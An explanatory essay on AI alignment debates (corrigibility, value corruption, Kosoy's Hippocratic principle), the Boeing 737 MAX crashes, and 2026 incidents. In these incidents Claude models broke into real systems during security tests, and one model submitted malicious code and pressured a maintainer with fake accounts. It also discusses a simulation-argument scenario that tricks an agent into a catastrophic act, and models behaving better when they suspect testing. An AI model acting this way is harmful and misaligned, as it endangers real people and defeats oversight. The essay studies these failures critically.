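Shah defended the prediction in the 2018 discussion of Christiano's definition. Shah argued that a well-motivated system would easily realize that it should help people understand their own values and avoid irreversible, high-impact acts until they do. It wouldn't need an exact definition of "irreversible". Most employees have a sense of which decisions need their manager's approval, and a system could likewise predict which acts a human would find crazy, and ask before taking them. People could also widen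 its responsibilities gradually and think for a long time before approving anything drastic.

Shah hoped that slightly wrong motives would also do limited damage, because a system that roughly wants people to correct it would help them fix whatever is still wrong with it. This would create something like a "basin of attraction" around corrigibility.

*alignment is not all you need* describes a similar view as familiar in AI safety circles. On this view, malfunctions are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe outside specific contexts, and will largely resolve themselves as AI systems become more competent.

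More competent systems make fewer mistakes on a given task, but people also give them more important tasks. If a system becomes ten times less likely to make a mistake, but its new responsibilities make each mistake a hundred times more harmful, the expected damage rises tenfold.

### Help that changes the person

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, agreed that separating motives from competence was useful, but denied that the urgent problems all lay on the side of motives. Dai was especially worried that well-meaning systems might corrupt the values of the people they were helping. There are several ways this could happen:

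- A system might give people so much power, or put them in such strange situations, that their moral judgment couldn't keep up.
- It might offer them things that they find irresistible, like a much stronger version of an addictive video game.
- While searching for ways to improve the world, it might find proposals that people approve of only because of some quirk in their judgment.
- It might sincerely offer a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

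Asking a human for approval may itself do the damage, so it doesn't solve this problem. Dai compared a human to a badly designed AI system that has passed safety tests on only a narrow range of inputs. A much more capable system would have to break its plans into questions that a human could safely consider, and it could be bad at this even with perfect motives.

Dai also doubted that a system could avoid irreversible acts without already knowing a lot about human values. Nobody can reverse every consequence of an act, so an act counts as "reversible" if people can undo its *important* consequences. Which consequences are important depends on what people value. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might think that humanity must not colonize space, and that any resource not spent on preventing suffering is an irreversible loss. A system that took all such views seriously would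 find almost no act safe.

The AI researcher Alexander Turner replied that a designer can measure impact without knowing the true values. The designer penalizes the agent for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals, which may be simple or even random. Turner reported that this had produced the desired behavior in then-unpublished experiments. Breaking a machine would incur a penalty because many goals require a working machine. But it is less clear that the penalty would stop an agent from offering a bad argument, since changing someone's mind might have little effect on what the agent could achieve.

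Christiano accepted that the corruption of values was a real problem, but thought it was separate and less pressing. He gave AI more than a one-in-three chance of becoming solidly superhuman within 20 years, and guessed that if it did, bad motives would destroy about 20% of the future's value. That is an expected loss of about 0.3% a year. He guessed that work on how values change would be about ten times less cost-effective than work on motives.

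Dai thought the two risks were comparable, but pointed out that even Christiano's ratio of ten to one justified some work on this problem. By Dai's count, about 20 people were working full-time on the motives of AI systems, so that ratio would have meant two people working on this problem, but there were none.

Shah thought the remedy was mostly social. A well-motivated system will help its operators think carefully about their values if they want to, but it is hard to see how any design could make the system do this for operators who don't. Shah was weakly optimistic that people would agree on the necessary caution. Dai asked why the same optimism didn't make work on motives less urgent too, since people could also agree to delay AI until they had solved that problem. Shah answered that it is easier to agree on rules for a future technology than to stop a process already under way.

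That answer is reasonable, but it makes the prediction that errors will stay small depend on the operators. A well-meaning agent can still do enormous harm by helping a reckless person, or a careful one who can't tell that their judgment is failing.

### Beliefs that redirect good intentions

Vanessa Kosoy went further, criticizing "trying to do what the user wants" as too vague to be a design goal and as a weak requirement even where its meaning was clear.

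Suppose an agent watches how people behave and infers what they value. If it makes bad assumptions about human behavior, it may infer and pursue something completely unrelated to their values. An observer could describe the agent as trying to help but mistaken about what people want, or as having the wrong goal. Kosoy argued that the choice between these descriptions depends on how the observer interprets the program, as well as on the program itself. Shah replied that someone who knew all the facts could usually tell which description was right, and thought that this agent was probably not aligned.

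Dai raised a similar difficulty about systems with several parts. In Dai's example, a perfect software imitation of a kind person can consult a very powerful question-answering machine, and the imitation carelessly asks a question that leads the machine to do something terrible. Shah regarded the imitation as well-motivated but incompetent, and thought the combined system had no single motive. Christiano said the combined system is not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such questions. On Christiano's view, an agent's alignment can depend on the situation its designers put it in, so they can't check its motives once and then turn to its competence.

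Kosoy's main example of a disastrous false belief involves a helpful agent, Alpha, and a hostile superintelligence, Beta, that Alpha has never met.

1. Beta runs many simulations of agents in Alpha's position.
2. Alpha reasons that most agents with its experiences are in such simulations, so it probably is too.
3. In Beta's simulations, helping the user requires an irreversible act that happens to serve Beta.
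4. Alpha performs this act in order to help, but it is really in the ordinary world, where the act is a catastrophe.

Shah replied that an agent would not be corrigible if it could predict the user's objection and acted anyway. Kosoy answered that Alpha might not predict an objection, because the simulated user would approve. Shah also saw no reason to think this scenario more likely than one in which the agent has bad goals, since the first advanced systems might never think about simulations.

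Shah used an analogy to explain the case for starting with motives. Someone will flip a fair coin 21 times, and you have to say whether heads or tails came up more often, without seeing the flips. Machine A is easy to build and reports each flip with a 1% chance of error. Machine B makes no errors, but you have only a 50% chance of finishing it in time. With machine A, you would be right about 97% of the time. If you tried to build machine B, you would be right 75% of the time, 50% from finishing the machine and 25% from guessing correctly when you didn't.

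Shah didn't intend this example as an accurate model of AI safety, and it assumes what Kosoy disputes. Machine A does well because its errors are independent and rarely affect the final answer. An agent with a false belief about its whole situation can make the same error in every choice. If machine A instead had a 10% chance of reversing all 21 reports, it would give the wrong answer 10% of the time, or nearly 13% if it also made its ordinary errors.

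Kosoy wanted designers to prove that an agent serves its user well under explicit assumptions, including assumptions about the agent's prior. Shah pointed out that this guarantee would depend heavily on the prior, as would a well-meaning agent's ability to avoid falling for Beta's trick. Kosoy accepted that the right prior would protect either agent, but argued that this showed good intentions alone are not enough. To write a proof, designers must at least state what they assume about the agent's beliefs.

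### The Hippocratic principle

Kosoy later proposed the "Hippocratic principle", which requires that an AI system not make things worse, in expectation, than they would be if the user handled them alone. People would lose little by running such a system, even if they could otherwise keep working on a better one.

For a finite list of possible worlds, the principle is:

Σ ζ(w) · max(0, U(w, T) − A(w, T)) ≤ ε, for every T

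Here w is a possible world, including what the user values in it, and ζ(w) is its probability under the agent's prior. T is when someone measures the result. U(w, T) is the expected value to the user at that moment if the user acts alone, and A(w, T) is the expected value if the agent is in charge. The agent's average shortfall must be at most ε, a small number.

Taking the larger of zero and the difference means that possible gains can't offset possible losses. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 99% chance that its plan will leave the user better off by 10 and a 1% chance that it will leave the user worse off by 500. An expected utility maximizer goes ahead, because the plan's expected gain is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9. The Hippocratic sum includes only the possible loss, which gives 0.01 × 500 = 5. If ε is 1, the agent has to find another plan.

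An agent can always satisfy the principle by leaving every choice to the user. To show that it could do better, Kosoy sketched a method for tasks that either succeed or fail:

1. The user regularly reports how likely success and failure are by various future dates.
2. The agent learns how the user would act over the next short period and what the user would report afterwards.
3. It picks at random from a fraction of the user's likely courses of action, namely those that lead to the best reports.
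4. It then returns to the user's normal way of working, and later repeats the process.

The agent might improve the reports without improving the user's prospects, for example by getting the user drunk. Picking at random from the best 10% of the user's likely courses of action limits this risk. If the user has a 0.1% chance of doing something that would corrupt the next report, the chance that the agent picks such an action is at most 1%. Short periods also help, because people with a hard task rarely expect to fail within the week, even if they expect to fail eventually.

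A commenter worried that the agent would miss good plans that humans misjudge, as they misjudge many of the best moves in chess. Kosoy accepted that the agent might do worse than an unconstrained one, but thought it could still be good enough.

The principle is more precise than "try to help", and in one respect more demanding, because good intentions don't excuse a risky plan. But the sum uses the agent's prior, so an agent that gives Beta's story far too much weight may calculate a tiny shortfall for a disastrous act. The principle also compares the agent with the user, so when the user would probably fail alone, the agent can satisfy the principle and fail too.

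### The Boeing 737 MAX

A July 2026 essay argues from two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that a system can do what its designers intended and still kill people. On October 29, 2018, a nearly new Lion Air jet hit the Java Sea at 400 miles per hour, killing all 189 people on board (Sterman and Quinn, 2023, *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters*). An Ethiopian Airlines jet crashed the following March, killing 157.

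Both airplanes had flight software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. Boeing added MCAS so that the new model would handle like earlier ones. On both flights, a sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down when it wasn't too high. The essay concludes that the software was aligned and made a mistake because it was "seeing" the world wrongly. The essay describes the circumstances as particularly unlikely and doesn't exactly blame the designers.

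The official investigations support the first part of this account. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee reported in 2019 that someone had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor during an earlier repair, so it read about 21 degrees too high. Ethiopia's investigators concluded in 2022 that false sensor data had triggered MCAS in the Ethiopian crash too. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed about MCAS's role but thought the Ethiopian report should have covered the crew's response in more detail.

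The investigations suggest that more than bad luck was involved. Each airplane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. The Indonesian report listed this reliance as a contributing factor. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, a Boeing engineer asked in 2015 whether the failure of one sensor would leave MCAS vulnerable.

The second sensor could have made warnings much more reliable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the nose is too high on one flight in 100,000, and that each sensor falsely indicates this on one flight in 100,000. If the plane uses one sensor, a warning is only 50% likely to be true. If it compares two sensors that fail independently and never miss a nose that is too high, a warning from both is 99.999% likely to be true, and a warning from only one must be false.

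Good's theorem applies to free evidence. Comparing the sensors wasn't quite free, since engineers would have had to write and test the software, but that work was tiny compared with the harm of a crash. After the crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required software that compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS from activating if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. A gap of 21 degrees would have been nearly four times that limit.

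Boeing had relied on pilots to deal with a malfunction. The US safety board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement MCAS would cause but not the sensor failure that would trigger it. A real failure also set off other warnings, which made it harder for a crew to understand what was happening. The House committee reported that in a 2012 simulation, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, rather than the usually assumed four, and judged the result "catastrophic".

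Any particular 737 MAX flight was unlikely to have a faulty sensor, but across thousands of airplanes flying for decades, some would. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The fault was in the procedure, and people could have found it by asking what MCAS would do with a false reading.

The case's implications for well-meaning agents are less clear, because MCAS followed a fixed rule and wasn't trying to help anyone. The essay responds that engineers could have built MCAS with a neural network, but a neural network wouldn't have given it a motive either.

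The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, which was strong evidence that he didn't want the nose down. A helpful copilot would have had good reason to stop pushing it down, but the software was designed to activate again a few seconds after each correction. The crashes don't refute Shah's argument, because it is about agents that would take such evidence seriously.

Boeing's 737 MAX is a better test, because its engineers presumably wanted passengers to arrive safely, yet their design error killed 346 people. The House committee also blamed commercial pressure and concealment, so the company's motives were mixed. Regulators could correct the error for the rest of the fleet, but they grounded it only after the second crash. Well-meant errors are less likely to stay small when the same design governs thousands of choices before anyone notices a fault.

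### Faulty beliefs and faulty choices

Several incidents caused by AI systems in 2026 raise a similar question about agents far more capable than MCAS. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

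At first sight, these look like sincere mistakes, because the models acted on what their operators had told them and breaking into a simulated company harms nobody. Kosoy had imagined a hostile superintelligence persuading an agent that it was in a simulation, but here a simple setup error and an honest instruction were enough to mislead the models.

Anthropic still judged the behavior misaligned. It found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

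The word "recklessly" matters because a false belief excuses an act only if the act would be sensible given that belief. Suppose finishing the test is worth 1 unit to the operator and breaking into a real company does 1,000 units of harm. If a model is 95% sure it is in a simulation, the expected harm of the attack is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units, so the model should stop and ask. It should go ahead only if it is more than 99.9% sure, and a model that has seen evidence to the contrary can hardly justify that much confidence.

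An agent can therefore go wrong by forming a bad belief, or by choosing badly given what it believes. One way to tell these apart is to correct the belief and see whether the behavior changes. If an agent attacks only because it believes no real people are involved, correcting that belief should make it attack less often.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, tried this after a separate incident in July 2026. During one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its security safeguards were off. The institute says no harm resulted.

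*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, although the model often said such an attack would be harmful when the institute asked about it separately.

These results make it hard to blame the attacks on ignorance. The model had the relevant fact and could often recognize the harm, but neither seems to have guided what it did. An agent trying to do what its operator wanted would normally take account of a harm it could identify so easily. In its October assessment of the incident, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

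The replay doesn't completely rule out a false belief, because the model may not have believed what the institute told it. Suppose it initially gave the target a 5% chance of being real. If it thought testers would be just as likely to make the same statement about an invented target, the statement should leave that figure at 5%. If it thought the statement was ten times as likely when the target was real, the figure should rise to about 34%. To settle this, researchers would need evidence of what the model believed when it attacked, and its answer to a separate question is only indirect evidence of that.

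Even this explanation doesn't justify the attack, because a 5% chance of harming a real person is a strong reason not to attack for the sake of a test. The explanation would still have to show why that chance had so little effect on the model's decision.

The same uncertainty affects the more encouraging results. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have behaved better because they had learned to give more weight to possible harm, or because they thought they were being tested. Researchers could look separately at the runs in which a model never mentions a test, although a model can suspect one without saying so.
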